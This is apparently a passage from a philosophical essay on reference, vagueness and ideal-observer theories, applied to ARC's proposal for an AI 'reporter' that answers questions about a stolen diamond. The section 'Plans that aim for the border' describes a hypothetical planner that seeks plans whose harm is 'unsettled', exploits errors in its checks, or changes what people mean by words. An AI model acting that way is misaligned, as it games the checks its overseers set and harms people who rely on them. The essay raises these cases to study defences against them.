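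Pettit describes a way to combine the two views. On the theory he and Frank Jackson defend, "red" refers to a physical property of surfaces, perhaps a certain way of reflecting light. It refers to that property because the property causes the appearances people rely on when they learn the word. People's responses explain how the word got its reference, but redness does not consist in those responses. We can therefore say that a tomato looks red *because* it is red, which is harder to say if being red is just being disposed to look red.

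Informed judgement might fix the reference of "theft" in the same way. It would pick out a pattern of taking, consent and rules, and an act could then fit that pattern regardless of what anyone thought of the act. This account requires less than the causal-historical theory, because the pattern can be as untidy as the law. But it assumes that informed people's judgements are consistent enough to pick out one pattern.

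### Who counts as suitable

Defining suitable people as those who apply the word correctly would make the rule true of every word, and so uninformative. Yates explains that Wright therefore requires a substantial description of the people and conditions, such as statistically normal people looking at a well-lit object in plain view.

The definition is still circular if the response is itself a judgement that uses the word. We could define a good thing as one that people would *approve of* without using "good" again, but if we define it as one that they would *judge to be good*, the word appears on both sides. Yates thinks this needn't be a serious problem, because whether somebody judges a thing good is a psychological fact, separate from whether the thing is good. An anthropologist could record what people call theft without having a definition of theft. But this doesn't help the people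 making the judgement. When the judges in Lakeman's case asked whether gold pieces were property, they couldn't have answered by working out what well-informed judges would say, because they were the judges and needed some other reason to decide.

Pettit identifies the right conditions for judging colour by looking at how people handle disagreement. If two people disagree about whether a jacket is red, they look for something that could distort one person's view, such as tinted glasses or a yellow street lamp. Favourable conditions are those without such influences, where people can best agree on a common property. The same procedure works for much of what people say about theft. We discount the opinion of someone who doesn't know that the owner agreed, or who has taken money from the thief, and most people would want a lawyer's opinion on the legal points. The procedure is less helpful when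 people disagree about whether a will harmed someone, because they may not agree on what would count as a distortion.

Ideal observer theories describe the suitable judge directly. Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that to call an act wrong is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. Such an observer knows all the non-ethical facts, can vividly imagine everyone's experience, and is impartial. Firth left out ethical facts because it would be circular to define wrong acts as those condemned by someone who knows which acts are wrong.

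Critics say that requiring impartiality makes the account circular again, because impartiality is itself a moral ideal. In *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics* (Taliaferro 2005), Charles Taliaferro notes that other critics deny that impartiality is morally desirable, and that the two objections can be used against each other. If philosophers disagree about whether impartiality is good, it isn't an obvious moral ideal. That is a fair reply to the charge of circularity, but a defender still needs a reason to require an impartial judge, and the natural reasons are moral.

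Firth conceded that his ideal observer would resemble God. In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Ben-Moshe objects that it is then unclear how we could know what this observer would think, or why we should care. He prefers Adam Smith's impartial spectator, whom people construct from ordinary experience. We see ourselves through other people's eyes, notice that some of them are misinformed or have a stake in the matter, and learn to imagine someone who is well informed and has no stake. Smith thought people do this because they want to deserve praise as well as receive it.

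A spectator constructed in a slave-owning society might be fair only to slave owners. Ben-Moshe therefore adds a stage in which the spectator considers the interests of everyone an action affects, without arbitrarily leaving anybody out. This spectator would condemn slavery. But a slave owner would deny that leaving out slaves was arbitrary, and it is hard to see how to answer him without relying on a moral view about whose interests count.

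It also matters when the suitable people live. Simon Blackburn observed that mistreating animals wouldn't become permissible if everyone came to think it was, because people would have become worse. The usual remedy is to tie the rule to people as they actually are now. Lewis's *Dispositional theories of value* (1999), which defines values as what we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, has the same difficulty. Lewis denied that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different, but admitted that his theory came "too close for comfort" to implying this.

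Yates reports an argument from Peter Railton against tying the rule to present people. Railton imagined a future in which humans reproduce by cloning and no longer care about kinship. Ed shares a taxi with Ethan, from whom he was cloned, and a stranger called Bill. Ed and Ethan don't know they are related, and Ed would get more out of talking to Bill. If present attitudes settle what is good, it might still be better for Ed to talk to Ethan, which seems an odd standard to impose on people who don't care about kinship. We want to keep our own standards in Blackburn's example but give them up in Railton's, and to tell the two changes apart we have to judge which is an improvement.

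### How to put the facts to people

Even suitable judges can give different answers when the same facts are described differently. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. When they described the cautious programme as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it. When they described it to another group as letting 400 die, only 22 percent did. Both descriptions are true and complete, so requiring judges to know the facts isn't enough to fix their answer.

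Expertise doesn't seem to solve this. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their verdicts about as much as it affected other people's. In a 2015 study, they found similar effects even among philosophers who said they were experts on those problems. Asking people to stop and consider other ways of describing the case didn't reduce the effects.

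A defender could count a verdict only if people would reach it under every fair presentation of the facts. The owner would surely call the diamond stolen whether she heard first about the glass copy or about the sale. For the disease programmes, there might be no such verdict, and the rule would then give no answer. That may be the right result, but we would still have to decide which presentations are fair, since a skilled lawyer can make almost any act sound innocent.

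Some facts may also be too complicated for anyone to understand. Often this doesn't matter, because the owner can call the man a thief without knowing how he got past the sensors. But it would matter in an example from Christiano and colleagues, in which people might need concepts that nobody has yet to judge whether an alien form of life has moral value. A summary in familiar words would leave out what they needed to understand. An imagined judge clever enough to understand it all might be so unlike us that, as with Firth's observer, we would have no particular reason to accept the verdict.

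### When informed people still disagree

Michael Smith, in his part of the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), argues that people expect informed agreement about morality but not about many other things. Someone who grew up in Leningrad and loves the city doesn't think a Berliner who loves Berlin is mistaken, but people who care about justice do think that those who don't care about it are mistaken. Smith concludes that an act is right if a person would want to do it after reasoning from valid principles, meaning ones that any rational creature would have reason to accept. One such principle might be that if someone is in pain and you can relieve it, you have some reason to do so.

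If there are no such principles, then on this account every claim that an act is right is strictly false. Smith allows that people might then revise their idea of rightness, for instance by making it relative to a group. Ideal observer theorists face the same choice. According to Taliaferro, some allow that ideal observers could disagree, while others see no reason to think they would.

Nobody can test ideal observers, but researchers have tested what happens when ordinary people become better informed. In September 2019, James Fishkin, Larry Diamond and their colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend. The voters read briefing papers, questioned experts and discussed policies in small groups with moderators. By the end, the share of Republicans who thought that undocumented immigrants should have to go home before applying to live in the United States had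 fallen from 79 to 40 percent. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn child a government bond had fallen from 62 to 21 percent.

These are large changes, and on many of the most divisive proposals the two parties moved closer together. But 40 percent is far from agreement, and the voters had friendly conversations that weekend as well as information, so it is hard to know how much the facts alone contributed. Also, because the voters were judging policies, they might have changed their minds about what would work without changing their view of what counts as harm.

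Information alone may do little to bring opposing views closer. In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 24 students who supported capital punishment and 24 who opposed it the same two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Both groups said that they had become more convinced of their original views. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock found no such backlash in three larger experiments, published in 2020. People generally moved towards the evidence they read, whichever side they had started on. This is more encouraging for informed judgement, but if both sides move the same distance in the same direction, they remain as far apart as before.

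Lasting disagreement among informed people about what counts as "stolen" is probably rare enough for the rule to work in most cases. Such disagreement could be common for "harm" and "wrong", and the rule would then give no answer in many of the cases people most want settled.

### Choosing whom to trust

Christiano and colleagues propose a way to handle questions of value without first describing an ideal judge. They want people to use an AI's honest answers to simpler questions when choosing which later versions of themselves to trust. They don't want to ask the AI how good an action's results would be, because they don't expect their methods to get a reliable answer.

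Suppose an AI is considering whether to lock a door tonight. It models both futures, and each contains a slightly different version of you tomorrow. You ask about what happens to these two people, and learn that one has eaten and the other has missed a meal. You don't try to work out the long-run effects of locking the door. You only decide which person you would rather have making decisions for you. The procedure then continues:

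1. From all the futures the AI is considering, you choose the person you trust most, H₁. This is usually yourself a day later, but it could be someone you think wiser.
2. The AI predicts whom H₁ would choose in the same way, and calls that person H₂.
3. It repeats this many times, until it reaches a final delegate.
4. It chooses the action that it predicts the final delegate would like best.

Each person in the sequence only compares people much like themselves, so no one has to judge anything far beyond their own understanding. By the end, the delegates may have learned enough to judge the distant future, including whether the alien life matters. Each judge chooses the next, whereas ideal observer theories specify the judge's qualities in advance.

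Christiano and colleagues offer this as a goal for an AI, not as a definition of "good". They hope that our future selves will have good judgement, which makes sense if there is something for them to get right. But someone who thinks that informed judgement *makes* things good could use the same procedure.

The proposal assumes that it is fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy while the AI gathers resources and keeps options open for them. It also assumes that people will be content with a future in which AI systems mostly provide the basics and wait for humans to work out what they want. People must be basically reasonable, and the AI must be able to reason, at least in outline, about what they want and would say. Until future humans decide the rest, the AI can act on the assumption that they won't want to be powerless, without having to predict the final delegate's opinions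 in detail.

Small errors could still add up. If each choice had a 1 percent chance of sending the sequence permanently off course, the chance of this happening at least once in a hundred steps would be about 63 percent. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already run this risk, since everyone makes choices each day that affect who they will be tomorrow, and can only hope that the changes are for the better. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that ordinary life avoids the problem. But in ordinary life nobody searches through a huge number of possible future selves for the one they would find most trustworthy, and such a search might find one who only seems trustworthy. Christiano and colleagues mention this danger in a footnote, and suggest that it might sometimes be better to trust a range of people than a single favourite.

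### Steering the sequence

Someone could also interfere with your judgement on purpose. Christiano and colleagues imagine a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible and shows you a carefully chosen ten-second advertisement. Five years later, you decide that paperclips are wonderful and devote yourself to making them. You were well fed and safe throughout, and at no point would you have noticed anything wrong with the person you were about to become. If your later judgement settles what is good, the advertisement did no harm.

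Their tentative answer is to compare this future with others that looked equally good beforehand. You could have seen any of thousands of advertisements that day, and you had no strong preference among them. In nearly all of those futures, you think a world full of paperclips would be bad. The AI can therefore discount the one version of you who disagrees, without knowing how the advertisement worked or even that anyone intended it to change your mind. The method assumes that manipulation is rare unless somebody selects for it. It also requires the AI to work out what would have happened if the marketer had acted differently, which may be harder than reporting what it expects to happen.

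The AI might find it easier to make future people pleased with the results than to do what they would have wanted. To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues propose having people in one possible future judge what happens in another, so that an AI gains nothing by making the people in a future easy to please.

However, the usual result isn't always the sound one. In another of their examples, breathing slightly different air drives people mad too gradually for anyone to notice. Most of the gas mixtures people might breathe would have this effect, so a comparison across them would count madness as normal. Their proposal therefore lets the AI set aside the majority result when there is good reason to think that an unusual situation is most like the conditions people are adapted to.

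This works for air, but it is harder to apply to changes of mind. Suppose a slave trader in 1780 hears a sermon that convinces him that slavery is wrong. If he had gone to any of a hundred other churches that morning, he would have carried on trading. The comparison would discount him, just as it discounts the man who fell in love with paperclips, and ordinary conditions in 1780 would not count in his favour. To treat the two men differently, the AI would have to know that the sermon gave the trader a good reason to change his mind and that the advertisement gave the other man no such reason.

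## Is it enough for a reporter to be right about clear cases?

Christiano and colleagues want a reporter to answer only questions that people already understand, and only when the right answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening. They call this narrow elicitation. ARC doesn't expect the reporter to judge whether a sermon gave a slave trader a good reason to change his mind, decide borderline cases, or teach anyone a new concept. Important things may also happen that people have no way to ask about.

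They think there is a good chance that being right about clear cases is enough for people to use powerful AI safely. People who are safe can leave the hardest questions to delegates they choose, and a world that is going well shouldn't contain many borderline cases that matter. They argue that if a plan leaves it ambiguous whether people are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong, so people can reject the plan without resolving the ambiguity.

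This is convincing about being alive but less so about being healthy. A woman whose blood pressure is 134/84 has hypertension by the American guideline but not by the European one, and this ambiguity doesn't mean that anything has gone wrong. ARC needs only the weaker claim that something has gone wrong if it is ambiguous whether people are *anywhere near* as healthy as they used to be. That claim is probably true, and a reporter could make this comparison between a predicted future and the present without deciding where hypertension begins.

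### Why people look well on camera

ARC mainly wants to know why the people in the predicted footage look well. In the ordinary story, the AI met their needs, they went on with their lives, and working cameras recorded them. But the same footage could come from a moving picture in front of the lens, from robots that look like people, or from actors trained to seem happy. Or the original people might be there, with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons. In all these alternatives, the footage looks normal only because somebody worked to make it look that way. The reporter has to distinguish the ordinary story from the rest, but it needn't explain the technology, and its answer can be just that something beyond human understanding happened.

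ARC has no formal definition of what it is for a model to know something. Instead, Christiano and colleagues list seven features. If a model gave answer A to a question and all seven were present, this would strongly suggest that it knew a different answer, A′, to be better:

1. The question is unambiguously about something "out there" in the real world, which they call Z.
2. A and A′ are very different answers.
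3. Z has effects that people can observe and roughly understand.
4. The AI understands how people use the relevant words, and would answer correctly wherever people could work out the truth about Z.
5. Z matters to the AI's own task, so the best output would have been different if Z had been different.
6. Some feature of the AI's computation reliably goes with Z, and this helps the AI to do its task well.
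7. Because of that feature, the AI's output in this particular case suits a world where A′ is right much better than one where A is right.

They don't claim that knowledge requires all seven features, and they leave the final verdict to human judgement. The diamond's location can easily have all seven. Ownership is less straightforward, because what the camera shows depends mostly on who people *think* owns the diamond. If a forged receipt fools everyone for good, who really owns the diamond may make no difference to the footage the predictor has to predict. The predictor may still represent who bought the diamond from whom, because sales leave traces, and a reporter could work out the owner from that. It is harder to see how a predictor could know in this sense that a theft was wrong, unless wrongness itself affects what happens, as Boyd's theory requires.

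### Chairs, flu and strawberries

In one of ARC's borderline cases, an AI describes the world as constantly changing physical fields, with no lasting objects. Someone asks it whether this is the same chair they were sitting on a minute ago. ARC thinks the AI should say yes, because people explain why the chair at 7:06 looks just like the one at 7:05 by saying it is the same chair. If somebody had swapped it for a lookalike, the explanation would be that this person chose a matching chair.

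Now suppose somebody replaced the whole chair within that minute, one tiny piece at a time. Whether it is still the same chair is a version of the puzzle about the ship of Theseus, whose owners replaced its planks one by one. ARC doesn't need the reporter to solve the puzzle, but it would be plainly false to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

In another case, people believe that flu comes from miasma, a kind of bad air, while the AI's model contains viruses. Ten people fall ill after a party, and miasma is the only explanation anyone has for such outbreaks. Christiano and colleagues would intuitively want the reporter to say that miasma was present, since something real causes these outbreaks. If a terrorist had poisoned everyone on the guest list, they would want it to say that there was no miasma. They regard this as a philosophical problem and wouldn't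 hold a wrong answer against a reporter.

Their first verdict is doubtful. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, complains that the causal theory threatens to make "phlogiston" refer to gas without oxygen, when the word refers to nothing. "Miasma" looks similar. A host told that miasma was present might air the room and then shake hands with everyone, so it would be more honest to say that the guests caught something from one another and that bad air, as such, did not cause it.

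The last case is a strawberry that an AI makes from scratch. ARC doesn't expect a reporter to report whether it is really a strawberry, because people have never settled which arrangements of atoms count as one. But the reporter can report where it came from. An ordinary strawberry grew on a plant descended from earlier plants that existed before the AI did anything strange, and those were clearly strawberry plants. If the berry has no such history, the person who asked can decide whether that matters to them.

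Causal history therefore matters here too, but the relevant history is that of the thing rather than the word. In Kripke's theory, a chain of speakers connects the name "Feynman" to Feynman, whereas in ARC's example a chain of plants connects this berry to earlier berries. Tracing a thing's history works well for ownership, because lawyers also establish title by tracing a thing back through sales, gifts and inheritances to an undisputed owner. Each step has to be legally valid, so the reporter must know the rules as well as the events. History helps less with harm. A reporter can use it to find out how a guard broke her wrist, but not to decide what to compare an insurer's losses with.

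### The mirrored dog

A reporter that answers only clear cases has to recognise them, and critics have argued that this already requires knowledge of human values. In their example, an AI can turn a thing into its mirror image, atom by atom. The diamond would still be in the vault after this, but a dog mirrored during an operation would look healthy and then starve. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and the mirrored dog couldn't live on the forms in the food on Earth. Even an autopsy would look normal to people who knew nothing about this.

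Moving or turning a dog is harmless, though, and a useful AI would have to treat those changes as harmless. The critics conclude that an AI can't tell which changes matter unless it knows what people value in a diamond and in a dog.

This argument overlooks the structure of diamond. Diamond's crystal lattice is its own mirror image, so the mirrored stone has the same nature as the paradigms, whatever anyone wants it for. Even the dog may be a clear case by ARC's standard. Someone who understood what had happened would know that the dog was about to starve, and would hardly report that the operation had gone well. The predictor can forecast the starvation, and people's ordinary use of "healthy" already shows that starving counts against being healthy. The critics' point is stronger for changes with less obvious results. If the operation left the dog fit but indifferent to its owner, somebody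 would have to say whether that mattered.

In their more general argument, a training method guarantees that the reporter never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and that it correctly answers "yes" in at least one case that people couldn't have labelled. Engineers could add that case to the training data, train a new reporter and repeat. If the method never failed, the process would end only when the reporter could answer every question, including questions about situations so strange that people would have to revise their concepts to describe them. How people revise their concepts depends partly on what they value. But the original data contained only answers to plain factual questions, so it is unclear where the reporter's knowledge of those values could have come from.

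One reply is that the process would stop early, because a set of examples contains limited information and training on it repeatedly can't add more. A realistic guarantee would also weaken as new cases accumulated. If a reporter were wrong in one new case in a thousand, it would have less than a 1 percent chance of getting through 5,000 without a mistake.

A better reply is that not every case needs an answer. If a machine takes the diamond apart molecule by molecule and reassembles it, there may be no fact about whether the original diamond is in the vault, and the reporter can answer that there isn't. A planner designed to protect the diamond can choose a plan that clearly keeps it in the vault. Similarly, people can make sure nobody is burning in a volcano without being able to decide whether every possible arrangement of molecules is a person. The reporter still has to recognise where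 the clear cases end, but this task is easier because it can leave some clear cases unanswered without misleading anyone.

### Concepts with more than one heir

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong studies what happens when it becomes unclear how a concept applies. He and Rebecca Gorman call it model splintering when concepts that work in one model of the world break down in another. If a broken concept is part of a goal, the goal breaks down too, which they call value splintering. Extending a concept to the new model is concept extrapolation, or value extrapolation if the concept is a value. They suggest that most descriptive labels stand for collections of features that usually occur together, and that the labels break down when those features no longer do. "Owner" fits this description, since the person who bought a thing is usually also the one who keeps it, may sell it and can call the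 police if it disappears.

In the interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong told Daniel Filan that an old concept sometimes has one real successor and sometimes several. Physicists' concept of energy is slightly different from the one they had before relativity, but clearly continuous with it. But the everyday idea behind "it feels hot today" has at least two successors: temperature as physicists define it and the sensation of heat.

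Armstrong's group has tested whether an AI can detect when two features that went together in training no longer do. In the training pictures, smiling people have the word "happy" written across them and unsmiling people have the word "sad". The AI then sees unsmiling people with "happy" written across them. It should detect the mismatch and produce several candidates for what it was supposed to learn, rather than silently settling on one.

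The number of candidates depends on what else the AI has seen. Armstrong describes an even simpler task with pictures of two digits, one above the other, either both zeros or both ones. People see two features that could decide the label, the top digit and the bottom one, but every curve of every digit would also sort the pictures correctly. Only new pictures, such as a zero above a one, show which features are likely to occur without each other. For "stolen" or "harmed", cases like the amulet and the unpaid tip would do this.

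### Yes, no and unsettled

A reporter that has found several candidates for what a word refers to still has to give an answer. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hartry Field argued in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) that in some cases there is no fact about which of two things a word refers to, and that we should regard it as partially referring to both. His example was "mass" as Newton's followers used it.

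Field gives a simpler example in a later paper, *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*. Before Newton, nobody distinguished mass from weight, so "heavier than" could stand for having more mass or for having more weight. A 30-kilogram rock on the Moon has three times the mass of a 10-kilogram rock on Earth but only half the weight, because the Moon's gravity is about a sixth of Earth's. On Field's view, there is no fact about whether the Moon rock was "heavier" in the old sense. A 100-kilogram rock on the Moon would have been heavier than the rock on Earth, because it has both more mass and more weight. Speakers could therefore say many true things with a word whose reference was not fully settled. Field adds that our words may fail to distinguish things that future physicists will separate.

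Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, worked out a similar approach to vagueness in general. He invented a word, "nice", with only two rules. A number above 15 is nice, and a number below 13 is not. The rules don't settle whether 14 is nice, so people could decide either way without contradicting them. Fine counts a sentence as true if it is true on every admissible way of making the language completely precise, and false if it is false on every one. Philosophers call this method supervaluation. It can also cover open texture, since a word may have no settled application to a case that nobody foresaw.

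From these ideas we can build a rule for a reporter. It considers every admissible reading of the question, meaning every way of making the words precise that respects their clear cases and their connections with one another. It then answers:

- *"yes"* if the answer is yes on every admissible reading;
- *"no"* if the answer is no on every admissible reading;
- *"unsettled"* otherwise, together with the facts and the point on which the readings differ.

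"Unsettled" is different from "unknown". If the predictor can't tell whether an employee had permission to move the diamond, the reporter should say it doesn't know, or give a probability.

The reporter has to apply the rule to the whole question at once. Fine's example is a blob on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "The blob is red" are both unsettled, but "The blob is pink and red" is false, because no admissible reading makes the blob both. A reporter that answered each part separately and then combined the answers would miss that the whole sentence is false.

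Papineau gives a reason to expect that "unsettled" won't usually be the answer. He agrees that nobody can say exactly which of our beliefs about a thing define the word for it, but he thinks this rarely leaves the reference open. One might define atoms as the smallest parts of matter that chemists can separate, as coming in a different kind for each element, or as combining in simple whole-number ratios. The same things satisfy all three descriptions, so it doesn't matter which of them belong to the definition. People need to tighten the definition only when the descriptions pick out different things, or some pick out nothing.

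Epistemicists would object that "unsettled" is never the right answer, because they think even vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can find. Childhood, for example, would have an exact last day. Field finds this unbelievable. If the epistemicists are right, the reporter should say "unknowable" instead, but the facts it gives alongside the answer would be the same.

A literally correct "yes" can also mislead people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, under supervaluation, it is true that there was some day on which a person was a child and after which they were not, since every precise reading of "child" draws the line somewhere. But for any particular day near the border, it is unsettled whether that was the last day of childhood. So a reporter that answers "yes" when asked whether there is an exact blood pressure at which hypertension begins should add that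 people have to choose the number.

### The missing diamond again

We can answer the six questions about the diamond once we specify what happened. An employee types in the right code at night, puts a glass copy on the pedestal and carries the real stone through a hole in the wall to the cellar next door. The owner made the hole, but never decided whether the cellar was part of the vault. Nobody gave the employee permission, and he means to sell the stone. On his way out he pushes over a guard, who breaks her wrist. A week later, the stone is still in the cellar. The owner has discovered the copy, the insurer has paid her claim and the company has dismissed the guard.

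| Question | Answer | Facts to add |
|---|---|---|
| Is it diamond? | No, if "it" is the thing on the pedestal | The real diamond is next door |
| Is it in the vault? | Unsettled | It is in the cellar, beyond the hole |
| Was it stolen? | Yes | Who took it, and what he intended |
| Whose is it? | Depends on the insurance policy | What the policy says, and whether the insurer has claimed the stone |
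| Was anyone harmed? | Yes | The guard's injury; how the others fared, and by what comparison |
| Is it safe? | No, if the owner is asking | It is undamaged, but the thief can still reach it |

The answer to "Is it diamond?" is no for the glass, which has the wrong nature to count as diamond on any admissible reading. The only difficulty is that "it" could refer to either stone, and the reporter can resolve this by answering for both.

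Some people would count any room that you can enter only through the vault as part of the vault, while others would count only what lies behind the steel walls. The reporter should describe the cellar and say that the word "vault" can be used either way. This probably tells the owner everything she wanted to know.

*Was it stolen?* Yes, on every admissible reading. The employee took someone else's property, meant to deprive her of it for good, and acted in a way that ordinary people would call dishonest. The vault's unsettled boundary doesn't matter, because a thief can steal a thing without taking it off the premises. If the employee had believed that the owner wanted him to move the stone, it would not have been stolen.

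*Whose is it?* After the theft, the diamond still belonged to its original owner, at least until the insurer paid. But many policies let an insurer that has paid for a total loss take over the property if it turns up, so ownership may have changed while the stone lay in the cellar. The reporter has to read the policy and find out what the insurer has done. It should say "unsettled" only if the policy is unclear and the law doesn't resolve the matter.

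If someone asks whether anyone was harmed, the reporter can say "yes" because the guard's wrist was broken. This holds even though it is unsettled whether the insurer was harmed, since the baseline could be a year without robberies or an ordinary year. If someone asks only about the insurer, the reporter should say that the answer is unsettled and give both comparisons.

When the owner asks "Is it safe?", she wants to know whether she will get the stone back, which rules out the reading that concerns only scratches. On the remaining readings, the diamond is not safe while the thief can return for it. The reporter could properly answer "yes" to a jeweller who asked whether the stone had survived the week. If the police were now guarding the cellar, the reporter would do better to give the probability of another theft, because people disagree about how small a risk must be for something to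 be safe.

### Plans that aim for the border

The diamond in this story ended up in a doubtful place by accident, but a powerful planner might put it there on purpose. Suppose engineers tell an AI to make money and to reject any plan for which the answer to "Will anyone be harmed?" is "yes". The AI can still choose plans for which the answer is "unsettled", and it has a reason to look for them if they make more money. It would search for these gaps much as tax lawyers do, but faster. For example, it might arrange for losses to fall on insurers, or on people who never quite had what they lose.

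One remedy is to accept only plans for which the answer is "no" on every admissible reading. This keeps the planner to clear cases but may leave it few plans to choose from. Opening a second bakery in a village leaves the first baker worse off than he would have been, so on at least one reading it harms him. If the AI has to avoid every unsettled harm, it can't open the bakery. It seems more workable to demand clear answers about death, serious injury and people's control over their own lives, and to refer other unsettled cases to a person. ARC proposes something close to this, though someone has to decide which harms belong on that list.

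A search can also find plans on which all the readings are wrong. Suppose a reporter has three readings of "healthy", each of which wrongly approves one plan in a thousand, and their mistakes are independent. All three will wrongly approve the same plan only once in a billion, but a planner that considers a trillion plans will find about a thousand of these. The mistakes probably wouldn't be independent either, because readings learned from the same examples tend to fail on the same cases. If people had never heard of left-handed molecules, the mirrored dog might have passed every reading of "healthy" they supplied, however many there were.

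ARC's questions about history offer some protection. The mirrored dog looks like yesterday's dog because a machine rebuilt every part of it, which is not why dogs usually look the same from day to day. A planner could reject the operation for that reason before anyone worked out what was wrong with it. It would also reject the harmless mirroring of the diamond, and perhaps a new treatment that saves lives in an unfamiliar way. Rejecting harmless plans is reasonable when the stakes are high and other plans are available, but not when a patient will die without the treatment.

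Finally, a planner could change what people mean by a word. If it persuaded everyone that a vault includes any room with a camera in it, the diamond in the cellar would clearly count as being in the vault. To prevent this, the reporter should interpret the words in a question as the asker and the asker's community used them before the plan began.

### Two heirs and one diamond

Disputes over ownership test the rule differently, because nobody is trying to exploit the word "owner". Most are about facts, such as whether a signature is genuine or whether the seller had already sold the stone to someone else, and a good enough predictor would get those facts right. So a dispute doesn't show that the answer is unsettled. If it did, the employee could unsettle the ownership of the diamond by hiring a lawyer to claim it for him.

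Some disputes remain even when everyone knows the facts. Suppose the owner recovers her diamond and then dies, leaving "my jewellery" to her niece and "the contents of the vault" to her nephew. The diamond was a pendant and was in the vault, the law allows either gift to take priority, and no court has chosen between them. It is then unsettled whether the niece owns the diamond, and also whether the nephew does. Yet it is true that one of them owns it, and false that each of them is the sole owner. Fine has a similar example about a throne with several pretenders. It may be unsettled whether any given pretender is the rightful monarch, but it is false that they all are.

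An auction house deciding whether to sell the diamond for the niece gets little help from the answer "unsettled". The reporter can help by forecasting how a court would rule, as long as it doesn't present the forecast as a report of who owns the diamond. A 70 percent chance that the niece will win is a good reason to wait for the judgment, but a report that she owns the diamond would be a reason to sell.

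A judge can't answer "unsettled" either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hrafn Asgeirsson distinguishes whether a borderline case *is* drunk driving from whether it *should count* as drunk driving. On his view, a judge is no better than anyone else at answering the first question, but someone who knows what the legislators intended may be better at answering the second. A reporter could also supply that knowledge and leave the decision to the court.

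It can also be unclear which readings are admissible. A lawyer might argue that a pendant isn't jewellery if its owner never wore it, and people might disagree about whether that is an acceptable use of the word. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, meaning that the border between "yes" and "unsettled" is also blurred and no further rule will make it sharp. The reporter can be cautious and treat the lawyer's reading as admissible. This does little harm if the reporter also says how unusual the reading is.

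When the court rules for the niece, it removes one of the readings, and the answer to "Does the niece own it?" becomes "yes", though nothing about the diamond has changed. The reporter's earlier answer was correct at the time, unless Jackman is right that later decisions help to settle what people's words meant all along.
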